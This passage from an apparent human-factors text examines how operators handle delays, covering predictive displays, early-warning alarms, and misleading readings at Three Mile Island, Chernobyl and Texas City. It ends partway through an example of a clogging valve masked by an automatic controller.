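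Players in Sterman's beer game counted only about a third of the beer that was on its way to them. Simple forgetting doesn't fit this result well, because the game leader explained the system beforehand, pennies on the board represented the beer in transit, and the players wrote down every order they placed. Adding up the outstanding orders takes some effort, but Sterman suggests that players also paid less attention to them because stock is more noticeable and directly costs money. If so, they had the information but gave it too little weight.

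Sterman also estimated that players behaved as though they needed 8.4 cases on order, when a four-week delay at four cases a week requires 16. This would mean they underestimated the delay itself, but the estimate is imprecise and is weaker evidence than the finding about β.

Brehmer and Elg's experiment separates the two explanations best, because each fire ended as soon as the student had sent out the first units. The students had no pending actions to lose track of, but they still didn't learn to match the number of units to the spread of the fire, so losing track can't be the whole explanation. They may have understood the delay but been unable to calculate its effect quickly enough.

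Attwood's remedies can't show whether operators misunderstand the delay or lose track of their own actions. A rule that allows one adjustment every five minutes leaves fewer actions to remember, but it also lets a person see more of what each action does. The chart recorder plotted the control setting as well as the temperature, so it could have helped with both problems. In a better test, operators would predict the result of one adjustment, and then of a second made before the first had taken full effect. Those who misunderstand the delay should get both predictions wrong, while those who only lose track should get the first one right.

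The effect of delay probably depends on the operator's experience. Beginners seem to understand the delay too crudely, and would benefit from an explanation and from watching one change run its course. The feedwater operators knew how the level behaved but struggled to keep track of the pending effects of three people's actions without reliable flow readings. They needed to hear each other's plans or have a display that calculated the combined result.

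## Do predictive displays and early alarms improve performance?

Engineers have known since the 1950s how to build a display that calculates the combined effect of everything already under way. In simulators, such displays usually help people react sooner and keep slow systems steadier. There is much less evidence that they help people work out what has gone wrong, and a display that predicts too far ahead can make control worse.

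### How does a predictive display work?

A predictive display uses a mathematical model that runs much faster than the plant. The computer sets the model to the plant's current sensor readings, runs it forward, and draws the result as a line extending into the future. It then repeats this with new readings.

The American engineer C. R. Kelley introduced the predictive display in 1958. *Developments in Predictive Displays for Discrete and Continuous Tasks* (Goillau, 1978) quotes his description of a version that restarted every 20 milliseconds. Resetting the model took 1 millisecond. The model ran 500 times faster than real time, so it covered the next 9.5 seconds in the remaining 19 milliseconds.

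What happens next also depends on the operator's actions, so the designer has to make an assumption about them. Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, distinguishes several options. In on-line prediction, the model holds the controls at their current settings, and the predicted line shifts as soon as the operator moves them. In exploratory prediction, the operator tries out a setting on the model and applies it to the plant only when the line looks right. If a plant runs automatically, the model must also include the automatic controller, which will keep adjusting valves throughout the predicted period.

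Clark, Banks and colleagues, in *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms*, propose an on-line display for the water level in a reactor vessel. It shows the level over the last 40 seconds and the predicted level over the next 40, between the low level that shuts down the reactor and the high level that shuts down the turbine. In their example, the level is slowly falling because too little feedwater is coming in. The operator lets in far too much, and the predicted level rises sharply before the real level responds, so the operator can reduce the flow straight away. They did not test the display on operators.

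The same display would have helped the mixing tank's operator, who overshot by correcting the same gap twice. At minute 10, with the incoming liquid at 60 °C, the display's line would have levelled off at 60 °C, and raising the setting to 66.1 °C would have raised that level to 66.1 °C.

### Extrapolating and simulating

The simplest predictive displays extend the current reading using its rate of change, and sometimes also how fast that rate is changing, without modeling the plant. More advanced displays simulate how the particular plant responds, and the most advanced also include outside disturbances that the designer can foresee.

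The table compares the first two kinds for the mixing tank, ten minutes after the incoming liquid jumps from 50 °C to 60 °C. By then, the outlet is at 53.9 °C and rising by 0.3 °C a minute.

| Minutes ahead | Extrapolation from the rate | Extrapolation that also allows for the slowing rise | Simulation of the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.5 °C | 55.3 °C | 55.3 °C |
| 20 | 60.0 °C | 57.0 °C | 57.8 °C |
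| 60 | 72.1 °C | 44.8 °C | 59.7 °C |

All three methods are adequate for predicting five minutes ahead. For an hour ahead, the straight-line prediction is 12 °C too high, and the extrapolation that is supposed to be more accurate predicts that the tank will end up colder than it started. The simulation is right at every point, but only because this example gives it the correct time constant and incoming temperature. If the inlet thermometer read 3 °C high, the simulated temperature would settle at 63 °C.

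Predictive displays differ from command displays, which show the operator only what to do. A pilot who has to climb to a new altitude, for example, sees how far to move the control but has to find the current altitude and rate of climb on other instruments. Clark and colleagues note that people need very little training to use a command display accurately, because the computer has already worked out the correct response. But the operator can't judge from the display whether the command is sensible. The pilots with an icing aid had a similar problem, since wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended an action.

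Goillau reports that McLane and Wolf (1967) found no significant difference in steering accuracy between people using command and predictive displays in a simulated submarine, but those with the predictive display collided with fewer homing torpedoes. This fits the idea that seeing where the submarine is heading helps most when something unexpected happens, though it is only one experiment.

### From automatic control to the control room

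In 1954, Ziebolz and Paynter described an automatic system in which a fast model predicted where the plant was heading and a controller corrected any difference from where it should be. Kelley kept the model but replaced the controller with a person, who saw the predictions on a display. He first tested the display in 1960 on a simulated high-speed submarine. Levelling out after a change of depth was easy with the display and virtually impossible without it.

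In a 1963 simulation of a lunar landing, a typist with a predictive display did better after a few tries than test pilots and astronauts without one. Warner had people bring a simulated object to a target as quickly as possible, which meant reversing the control at exactly the right moment. Their timing was about equally accurate in every version of the task when they had a predictive display, but without one their performance generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict.

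Predictive displays may also be useful for training. In one runway-landing simulation that Goillau describes, people who had practised with a predictive display later did better on a conventional display than people who had trained on it. A predictive display immediately shows the eventual effect of each control movement, so it could help operators learn about the kind of delay that Attwood's machinemen never understood. In some studies, though, people without the display eventually caught up.

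Predictive displays were slow to reach control rooms. A 1975 review found no documented operational use. In 1982, Clark and colleagues wrote that the nuclear industry had not yet explored them and that some of the early experiments "might best be described as demonstrations". Most of those experiments involved vehicles, which have much shorter delays than most industrial processes.

### How far ahead should the display look?

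Goillau tested predictive displays with 15 students, who had to keep two unstable pointers between 45 and 55 on a scale of 0 to 100 for five minutes at a time. They could see only one pointer at once, and a random disturbance that changed about every ten seconds pushed on each pointer. The display showed a line predicting the pointer's movement over the next 5, 15 or 30 seconds, or showed no prediction. In some trials the prediction was extrapolated from the pointer's position, speed and acceleration, and in others it came from an exact simulation of the system.

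On average, the extrapolation line cut the time outside the limits by up to 40%, and the simulation line cut it by up to 70%. When the pointers responded slowly, students did almost equally well with either line, although extrapolation took more effort. Simulation was clearly better when the pointers responded quickly.

Overall, students did best with a 30-second line when it was extrapolated and a 15-second line when it was simulated. On the fastest pointers, Goillau estimated that the best length for the simulated line fell from about 23 seconds with no disturbance to about 10 seconds with the strongest. These estimates are rough because students used only three lengths.

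The way the pointers moved helps to explain this result. The control and the disturbance together determined how fast a pointer's acceleration changed, so the two predictions were related as follows:

simulated position = extrapolated position + K × (control − disturbance) × t³/6

Here t is the number of seconds ahead and K is how strongly the pointer responds. The advantage of simulation comes from the last term, which makes the line react as soon as the student moves the control, whereas an extrapolated line reacts only once the acceleration has changed.

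But the same term projects the current disturbance forward as though it would last. Its effect on the line grows with the cube of time, so it is eight times as large at 30 seconds as at 15. If the disturbance changes at random every ten seconds on average, it has a 22% chance of lasting 15 seconds and a 5% chance of lasting 30. The far end of a long simulated line was therefore often badly wrong, and all but one of the students said they steered by the end.

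Extrapolation is sensitive to noise. In an earlier pilot study, Goillau calculated the rates from successive readings without smoothing them enough. Students complained that the line "swung about erratically", and they made less product with it than with no prediction. For the pointers, he took the rates directly from the simulation, which isn't possible in a real plant. Real sensor readings would need smoothing, which adds delay.

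### A trial with experienced operators

Goillau then tried extrapolation on a chemical reactor at Warren Spring Laboratory in Britain. The vessel, valves and pumps were real, but water replaced the chemicals. A computer calculated how much heat the reaction would have produced and used steam to supply it. Three extra pens on a chart recorder showed straight-line forecasts for 10, 20 and 30 seconds ahead.

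Four experienced operators ran the reactor with and without forecasts of its temperature. Their average calculated profit rose from £80 to £138 a batch. Four operators also ran it with and without forecasts of acidity, and average profit rose from £70 to £78, but the increase was not statistically significant. Goillau attributes the difference to acidity changing too quickly for such a simple forecast.

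The forecast may not have caused the £58 gain. The temperature was steadier with the forecast, but not significantly so, and profit also depended on how long a batch took and how much steam, water and reagent it used. The operators said the forecast was of little practical use because the temperature didn't vary enough to need one. Goillau suggests they may have used it without realising it. They may also have changed something else about how they ran the batches, and with only four operators it's impossible to tell.

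### Does an earlier alarm lead to a better diagnosis?

All of these tasks involved steering, but operators who supervise automation more often have to find out why an alarm has sounded. *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, by Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues, reports the best test of whether prediction helps with that.

Sixty-one chemical-engineering students monitored a simulated distillation unit that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. It had 23 measured variables, eight of them with alarms. In each scenario, a fault such as a failed pump or hot-oil supply set off one alarm after another as its effects spread. Students could click on any variable to see a graph of its last 20 seconds and choose a diagnosis from a list whenever they were ready. They scored 1 for the right fault, 0.5 for a wrong fault in the right part of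 the unit, and 0 for anything else.

Each student did three scenarios with early warning and three without, in random order. The first scenario of each type was practice. The early-warning version added a panel that listed alarms predicted to occur soon and the time remaining until each. On average, a warning appeared 28 seconds before its alarm.

| | With early warning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to diagnosis | 124 seconds | 144 seconds |
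| Median time to diagnosis | 101 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Mean accuracy score | 0.648 | 0.701 |

Students were significantly faster with early warning. Before comparing the times, Adhitya and colleagues left out six unusually slow diagnoses, four with early warning and two without. This may have slightly widened the gap between the means but would hardly have affected the medians.

When the pump began to fail, the warning for the first alarm appeared at 10 seconds, and the alarm sounded at 24 seconds. Click records show that 17 of the 31 students who had the warning opened the graph for the affected variable, 8 of them before the alarm. Across the four scenarios that counted, the first warning came an average of 18 seconds before the first alarm, which is close to the 20 seconds that students saved.

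Accuracy was slightly lower with early warning, but the difference was not significant. If we treat every diagnosis as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.16 to a gain of about 0.05. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a moderate loss is possible.

Adhitya and colleagues explain that the warnings gave students the same information as the alarms, only sooner. A student who didn't know that a failing pump first heats the top of the column wouldn't learn it from a warning about the heat 14 seconds earlier. The students, who were instructed to be both fast and accurate, could have used the extra seconds to check more graphs, but on average they answered sooner instead. They couldn't act on their diagnoses, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings would have helped them return the unit to normal sooner. To measure that, Adhitya and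 colleagues propose letting participants correct the fault and timing how long the plant stays abnormal.

### Did the warnings harm weaker students?

Adhitya and colleagues also compared the 21 students with the highest total scores and the 20 with the lowest. The high scorers averaged 0.94 with or without early warning. The low scorers averaged 0.46 without it and 0.29 with it.

Low scorers with early warning also clicked less, 3.8 times per scenario instead of 5.8, and more of their clicks went to variables that had set off alarms. They may have settled on the first explanation that fitted the early alarms without looking at much else. If so, early warnings are most likely to mislead low scorers, who most need help.

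This comparison is weak evidence, however. Adhitya and colleagues grouped students by their scores on the same four scenarios that they then compared. High scorers needed at least 3.5 points out of 4, so none of them could have lost more than half a point under either condition, even if the warnings had harmed good students too. The low-scorer result rests on 20 students and 80 diagnoses, and Adhitya and colleagues report no significance test for it. A better test would first rank participants on separate scenarios, and would use real operators, who know their own plant far better than these students knew the distillation unit.

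### Would a good trend graph do as well?

Predictive displays may help partly by making change easier to see. In *Comparing Rate-of-Change Cues in Trend Displays for a Process Control System*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2011) had undergraduates use trend graphs that also showed the rate of change, either as a number or as a linear shape. The shape was particularly beneficial. Operators with such a cue still have to make their own forecasts, but they don't have to estimate a slope from a wavering line. In *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (2015), some of the same researchers studied forecasts shown within a diagram of the plant.

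Parush, Shtub and Shavit (2001), in *The Application of Project control Techniques to Process Control*, tested several displays on a simulated power plant. Operators had to detect and handle faults, some in one part of the plant and some affecting all of it. Displays that showed information over time significantly reduced response times, whether or not they included a prediction. This is good evidence for showing the recent past, as Attwood's results with a chart recorder also suggested, but it doesn't establish that adding a forecast helps further.

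The distillation experiment comes closer to separating the effect of early warning from that of trend graphs, because students had the graphs in both conditions and were still 20 seconds faster with early warning. But the graphs showed only the previous 20 seconds, and students had to click to see them. Predicted alarms might help less in a plant where longer graphs are always visible.

### When the prediction is wrong

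The distillation students never faced a false prediction. The system predicted all 19 alarms in the four scenarios. In a real plant, some predicted alarms would never sound, and operators might come to discount the warnings as they do other false alarms.

Wrong predictions can lead people to fix problems that don't exist. In a 1970 study by Rouse, which Goillau describes, participants guided a simulated aircraft towards a runway by giving instructions to its pilot. They did worse with a 40-second prediction than with a 20-second one, because they wasted time correcting errors predicted far ahead that would never have occurred.

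Traffic displays in cockpits are especially prone to prediction errors, because an intruding aircraft's path depends on what another pilot decides. Suppose an intruder is flying 8 nautical miles a minute and the display projects a straight path. If the intruder immediately turns by 30 degrees, the predicted position is wrong by about 4 miles after one minute and about 8 after two. A pilot who turns early to avoid the predicted path could end up closer to the actual path.

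A broken sensor causes a different kind of error. At Buncefield, a display that extrapolated from the stuck level gauge would have drawn a flat line while the tank filled. A display that simulated the tank from its inflow would have predicted a rising level, but each new prediction would have started from the stuck reading. Operators would have kept seeing the same predicted rise while the displayed level stayed flat. That could have revealed the fault, but only if they compared earlier predictions with later readings. A display could make this comparison easier by keeping its earlier predictions on the graph next to the readings.

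### Does it help to show the uncertainty?

Showing a forecast's uncertainty should in principle improve performance, because the same forecast can call for different actions. Suppose the mixing tank's display predicts 60 °C and the product spoils at 65 °C. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C, the chance of spoiling is about 0.6%. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, it is about 5%. Under the threshold of about 2% given earlier for the tank, the operator should intervene only in the second case. A display that shows only a single line at 60 °C looks the same in both cases, so the operator can't tell them apart.

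There is little evidence on whether people can use such information. In another of Goillau's experiments, students scheduled work for furnaces in a simulated steelworks, and the display showed the range of times within which each load might arrive. They still made more scheduling errors when arrivals became uncertain. When the ranges became very wide, they made slightly fewer errors, apparently because they had stopped using the display as intended. Goillau didn't test a display without the ranges, so the experiment shows only that displaying uncertainty doesn't cancel out its effects. The students might have done even worse without the ranges.

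Related evidence gives no strong reason for optimism. Graded alarms, which show how likely a fault is, have had mixed results, and people in the dot experiments seem to have ignored the confidence ratings beside the aid's answers. An operator could similarly look at the middle of a shaded band and ignore its width.

Goillau's pointer experiment supports the simpler remedy of ending the line where the forecast stops being useful. His students steered by the end of the line, whatever its length, so a shorter line kept them from following the least reliable part of the prediction. The right length depends on how quickly the plant responds and how often something disturbs it, so a line that suits steady running may be too long during a start-up.

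## What happened in control rooms when early signs and slow readouts disagreed?

Nobody got hurt in the experiments when a participant believed the wrong display. Accident investigations describe, sometimes minute by minute, what trained crews did when far more was at stake. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Texas City, the operators had hundreds of readings but no reliable reading of the quantity that mattered most.

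### Three Mile Island: high level, falling pressure

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened because pressure in the cooling system had risen. It should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

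| Approximate time | What the displays showed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | The relief valve's light came on and went out again | The valve opened and stuck |
| 4:02 | Pressure was low, and emergency pumps started by themselves | Coolant was escaping through the valve |
| 4:05 | Pressurizer level was high and rising, so operators cut the emergency water | The system was losing water |
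| 5:15 to 5:40 | The main coolant pumps were shaking, so operators switched them off | The pumps were moving a mixture of water and steam |
| 6:20 | Operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one | The leak stopped, but the core was already badly damaged |

The light on the control panel came on when the control system sent power to open the valve, and went out when the power stopped. The operators took the dark light to mean that the valve had closed. But the light would have gone out whether the valve closed or stuck open, so it was not evidence that the valve had closed.

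The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the reactor's cooling system, with water at the bottom and steam at the top. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so the operators used the pressurizer level to judge how much coolant they had. This usually works. If a pipe leaks low in the system, the pressurizer level and the pressure both fall.

The stuck valve, however, was at the top of the pressurizer. As steam escaped, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The bubbles took up space and pushed water into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer's water level rose while the system was losing water. Swell in a steam generator misleads operators in a similar way.

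The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its steam cushion the pressure can jump suddenly. They saw a high water level there, concluded that there was too much water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the water the reactor had lost.

The falling pressure should have made them doubt this, because extra water would have squeezed the steam cushion and raised the pressure. A high level with falling pressure fits a leak at the top of the pressurizer much better than it fits an overfilled system. But an operator who thinks only of leaks low in the system will wrongly count the high level as evidence against a leak. The mixing tank's operator made the same kind of mistake by treating a rise of 3.9 °C as a sign that the heater was fine.

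Another sign was the heat of the pipe that carried away the valve's discharge, but operators knew that a small leak had kept it hot for some time. This gave them a harmless explanation, which had been correct until that morning.

The alarm printer was little help. It listed alarms in the order they occurred, and at one point it was more than two and a half hours behind. Such a printer's delay grows with the number of alarms waiting to print. If it prints 15 lines a minute and 100 alarms a minute arrive for ten minutes, the last of those 1,000 alarms will print 67 minutes after the first one sounded, when it is already 57 minutes old. Unlike the lag of a slow temperature probe, which stays about the same, the printer's delay is longest when operators most need the information.

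President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also blamed their training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. In one of those incidents, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators also cut the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor suffered no damage because it had been running at very low power.

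### Chernobyl: a safety margin that nobody could see

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of one of its turbine generators. The best-known official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It revised the group's 1986 report, which had relied on what Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna.

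Control rods absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. The operating reactivity margin measures how much of this absorption is in the core, in units of standard rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a reactor of this type normally ran with a margin of 28 to 32 rods. Below 26, the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down.

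After the operators reduced the power that night, xenon, a by-product of the reaction that absorbs neutrons, built up. They pulled out rods to compensate, which left the margin low.

| Time | Reactor | Margin, as later worked out |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Running at half power for about 11 hours | Below the minimum for several hours, according to later Soviet reports |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power drops to 30 megawatts of heat | Unknown |
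| 01:00 | Operators are pulling out rods to raise the power | Below 15 rods |
| 01:03 | Power steadies at about 200 megawatts, when the plan was 700 | Below 15 rods |
| 01:22:30 | The test is about to begin | 8 rods |

The figure of eight rods was calculated after the accident, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*. During the test, the operators depended on a computer about 50 metres from their console. It collected data from about 4,000 points and took 10 to 15 minutes to process them all and calculate the margin. If each result stays in use until the next one is ready, some of the readings behind it can be almost half an hour old by then.

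The designers intended the system for steady running, when a reading from half an hour ago is nearly as good as a new one, but that night the power had collapsed and the rods were moving. The other displays were also poor, because the detectors inside the core didn't work at such low power and the ones outside couldn't show how the power was distributed within it. The IAEA comments that an operator in this position had to rely mainly on experience and intuition, and might have to make up to 1,000 control movements an hour.

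Nuclear Engineering International says the operators would not have known about the eight rods because the calculation took so long. That convincingly explains why they didn't know the exact number at 01:22:30, but not why they kept running the reactor with a margin below 15. The margin had been that low for at least 22 minutes, longer than the computer needed. If the later reports are right, it had also been too low for several hours the day before.

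Another reason is that the computer became unreliable around the time of the test. The IAEA thinks it likely that the operator did not know the margin's value during the critical period, though he probably knew that xenon was reducing it and so had an early sign of its direction.

The operators also didn't know what the number meant for safety. They believed the margin mattered because they needed enough rods in the core to spread the power evenly, and nobody had told them that a low margin also made the reactor less stable. When water in the core turned to steam, the power tended to rise, which made more steam, and this effect grew stronger as the rods came out. Even if the display had updated every second, operators who saw it as a guide to spreading the power would still have given it too little weight.

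Even the emergency shutdown had become dangerous. Each rod had a length of graphite below its absorbing section, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, there was water below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the shutdown could increase the power there for the first few seconds. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

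During the test, four of the eight coolant pumps slowed down with the turbine that powered them. Less water flowed and more of it turned to steam. The IAEA thinks it likely that the steam began to raise the power and that inserting the rods then made the surge destructive, but says nobody knows for certain what started it. If this is right, the lead time had run out before the test began, because the obvious emergency action no longer worked. The operators would have had to restore the margin first, or avoid losing it.

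The advisory group changed its mind about several supposed violations. In 1986 it had reported that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts. There was no such rule, although the group thought there should have been. It had also said that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had blocked, would have saved the reactor, but it now thought the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor earlier. The operators did break the rule about the margin, and this turned out to be more serious than the group had first thought.

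The revised report puts much more of the blame on the design. Engineers had found the problem with the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody fixed it. The group still calls critical actions of the operators "most ill judged", and objects most strongly to their changing the test on the spot. Dyatlov (1991), in *How it was*, attributes the accident entirely to the design. He was the senior officer on duty and had spent four years in prison for the accident, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design.

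After the accident, engineers added a numerical display of the margin to control rooms of this type. That was an improvement, but the IAEA also questions the margin as a measure, because fifteen rods' worth of absorption can be arranged in the core in ways that do little in the first seconds of a shutdown. The operators needed to know where the rods were as well as how much they were absorbing.

### Texas City: a tower that seemed to be emptying

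The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180 at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower that separated light hydrocarbons from heavy ones.

A high-level alarm sounded at 3:05 on the morning of the refinery explosion, according to the investigators' early findings, reported in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast* (2005). A second high-level alarm never sounded. From 7:30 a.m., the level reading fell back towards normal, and it was still falling when the explosion happened at 1:20 p.m.

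In fact the tower was filling up. The operators pumped liquid in for more than three hours while the valve that should have let it out was closed. At 1:04 p.m. the control system showed 7.9 feet (2.4 metres) of liquid, but the real level was 158 feet (48 metres). Soon afterwards, liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight forced open three relief valves. Flammable liquid shot out of a nearby stack and formed a cloud of vapour. The engine of an idling pickup truck probably ignited it.

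The level gauge could measure only the bottom few feet of the tower. It sensed the liquid's upward push on a rod, which grows stronger as the liquid covers more of the rod. Once the rod is fully covered, adding liquid makes no difference, and the push is proportional to the liquid's density. The operators were heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so the gauge showed a falling level.

The gauge was wrong because it was outside its valid range, not because it was slow, so waiting for it to catch up would have made the operators more confident in a false reading. They had some reason to be wary, because BP had started the unit despite staff reports of faults in the level indicator and in the glass tube that gave a direct view of the level.

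The flow readings could have exposed the error, as they could have at Buncefield. The level rose by roughly 150 feet in a little over three hours, or nine to ten inches a minute on average. A working gauge that covered only a few feet would have gone from its lowest reading to its highest within minutes.

The control room operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the liquid going in. The CSB found that the display didn't give operators enough information about the imbalance between inflow and outflow to alert them. To notice the imbalance, the operator would have had to look up the inflow elsewhere, remember it and compare it with the outflow, and had little reason to try because the level reading was reassuring.

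The 3:05 alarm was a weaker sign than it looks now. CSB found that most startups of this unit had produced high levels in the tower. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 startup in 1,000 ends with the tower overflowing, and that the alarm sounds in all of those and in 90% of the others. The alarm raises the probability of an overflow from 0.10% to 0.11%, so an operator would be right to learn almost nothing from it. Managers were better placed to act, because they could have asked why an alarm for an abnormal level kept sounding during normal startups. Neither BP nor Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, investigated those high levels.

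CSB argues that blaming the operators and supervisors would miss the more important causes. The operators were probably exhausted from working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had cut the central training department from 28 people to eight and had no simulator for practising startups. An earlier staffing assessment had recommended a second control room operator for every startup of the unit, but BP didn't assign one that day. The outgoing shift also told the incoming one too little about the state of the tower.

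### A low injury rate and a dangerous refinery

BP's managers relied on Texas City's very low personal injury rate, and the CSB concluded that this had given BP a misleading picture of the risk of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

The rate is the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time employees. A refinery with 2,000 employees and ten such injuries in a year has a rate of 0.5. BP counted a death the same as an injury, so a year with nine minor injuries and one death would have the same rate as a year with ten minor injuries.

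Most injuries at work are things like falls, cuts and strained backs. A company can reduce these with handrails and gloves while its relief valves and level gauges get worse. If a refinery's injury rate would be just as low with badly maintained equipment as with good equipment, a low rate has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence about the risk of an explosion. Managers who watch the rate closely would learn as little about that risk as the operators at Three Mile Island learned about the valve from its indicator light.

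The injury rate mostly measured something other than the risk of an explosion, so it wasn't a late sign of one. Many other signs were relevant to that risk. The stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and 23 people had died at the refinery in the previous 30 years. Several audits and surveys had found serious safety problems. One of the key risks identified for 2005 was "Texas City kills someone". CSB describes the typical response of BP's managers as "too little, too late".

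None of the eight releases had ended in a disaster like the one in 2005. This may have reassured managers, but it is very weak evidence of safety. If every release has the same chance of causing a disaster, eight without one are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance as high as 31%. It would take about 60 harmless releases in a row to bring that limit below 5%, and a refinery that had released flammable liquid that many times would not be well run.

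The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. CSB found that this focus had drawn attention away from rarer but catastrophic accidents.

The case against the managers is stronger in one respect than the case against the operators, who were tired and had a false reading when they misjudged one startup over a few hours. The managers had years to respond to repeated incidents and could have ordered an investigation at any time. Instead, BP set targets for cutting the budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005.

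### How hindsight changes the evidence

People who read about Three Mile Island today soon learn that the valve was open, which makes the falling pressure seem impossible to overlook. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know how it ended.

To be readable, an accident report has to leave out hundreds of readings that turned out not to matter. The few clues that remain all point to the same answer, so it looks more obvious than it was at the time. The operators had to pick those clues out from all the other readings.

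If a control room has 600 displays, and each has a 2% chance of looking odd for some harmless reason at any moment, about 12 will look odd at any moment on an ordinary day. After an accident, investigators know which system failed and can go straight to its displays. If one of them looked odd, they count it as a missed warning, even though it may have looked just as odd the week before. At Three Mile Island, the discharge pipe had already been running hot as a false lead before the night when its heat was a sign of a real failure.

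It is fairer to judge a clue by how often it had appeared when nothing was wrong. By that standard, the alarm at Texas City was a poor clue. The combination of high level and falling pressure at Three Mile Island was a much better one, because overfilling doesn't produce it. Even so, the Davis-Besse crew had earlier reacted to it in the same way as the Three Mile Island crew. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake with the same displays, the displays and the training are more likely to be at fault than the individuals.

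Some of the operators' decisions were wrong even given what they knew at the time. The startup procedure at Texas City required the operators to send liquid out of the tower while they filled it, and they didn't need to foresee an explosion to follow it. The operators at Chernobyl knew that the margin had a lower limit, though they may not have known why it mattered.

### Why accident reports can't show how often operators get it wrong

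Investigators study accidents, so they mostly see the cases in which a warning didn't prevent one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 occasions when an early sign indicates a fault and a slower display looks normal, the fault is real in 50. Operators act on the early sign in 45 of those and prevent an accident each time. They dismiss it in the other five, and an accident follows each time.

Operators dismissed the early sign in all five reports, but in only 10% of the cases with a real fault. If much worse operators had dismissed it in half of those cases, there would have been 25 accidents, and the early sign would still have been dismissed in 100% of the reports. The percentage of reports in which operators dismissed the early sign therefore does not measure how good the operators are.

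The reports also leave out the 950 occasions when there was no fault. On those occasions, an operator who trusted the slower display was right. Someone who learned only from accidents would conclude that operators should always believe the early sign, without seeing how many needless shutdowns that would cause. Collecting more accident reports doesn't solve this. For example, CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects Texas City with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo. Such comparisons can reveal a recurring hazard, but they don't add information about startups that went well.

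It's also hard to tell from a report how much weight an operator gave to each display. Three Mile Island provides the best evidence, because the operators could see both the level and the pressure, and they acted on the level by cutting the water. At Texas City, the control room operator may never have compared the level with the inflow, because the inflow wasn't on his screen. If he didn't, the accident doesn't show that he gave the comparison too little weight. At Chernobyl, the operators probably had no current value for the margin, so that accident is better evidence about a missing display than about how people combine two displays that disagree.

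Investigators have stronger evidence about the equipment. Engineers can trace the wiring of a valve light and see that it shows the command sent to the valve. They can time a computer, or calculate what a flooded gauge will read as the liquid warms. The CSB tested the instruments from Texas City, examined the electronic records and carried out 370 interviews. The findings about the instruments don't depend on what a frightened operator remembered afterwards. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a display *can* mislead a trained crew in a particular way.

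Explanations of why people acted as they did are less certain. Within six years of the Chernobyl accident, investigators had seen the actual rules and found that some of the operators' reported "violations" had not broken them. The physical explanation changed too, because the Soviet experts had not mentioned the defect in the control rods at the 1986 meeting. The IAEA warned that new information might change the account again. These revisions removed much of the support that the 1986 report had seemed to give to the claim that operators ignore safety limits.

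To find out how often operators misjudge conflicting displays, researchers also need cases that ended well. The study of 495 air traffic alerts included such cases because it examined alerts from everyday operations, whether or not anything went wrong. For control rooms, researchers could use a simulator to give new crews the Three Mile Island readings without telling them the outcome, mix in harmless faults that look similar at first, and count both missed leaks and needless interventions. CSB compiled data on 19 startups of the Texas City unit, which provide part of such a comparison. High levels were routine in those startups, but the data can't show whether the operators had noticed them, worried about them or stopped thinking of them as a warning.

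## What happens when automation hides or delays the signs of its own failure?

The level gauge at Texas City gave a false reading, but an accurate gauge can be just as misleading if an automatic controller is holding the reading steady. Controllers cancel disturbances, and they also cancel the effects of many faults. This hides the fault until the controller can't correct any further.

### A valve that slowly clogs

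In the earlier tank example, the automatic valve jammed. Now suppose the valve still moves but is slowly clogging with sludge. When clean, it lets out 100 cubic metres an hour fully open and proportionally less partly open. Liquid flows in at a steady 60 cubic metres an hour, so the controller normally keeps the valve 60% open. The sludge cuts the valve's maximum outflow to 95 after one hour, 90 after two, and so on.

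| Hours since the clogging began | Valve opening | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2.00 m |
| 4 | 75% | 2.00 m |
| 6 | 86% | 2.00 m |
| 8 | 100% | 2.00 m |
| 9 | 100% | 2.13 m |
| 10 | 100% | 2.50 m |

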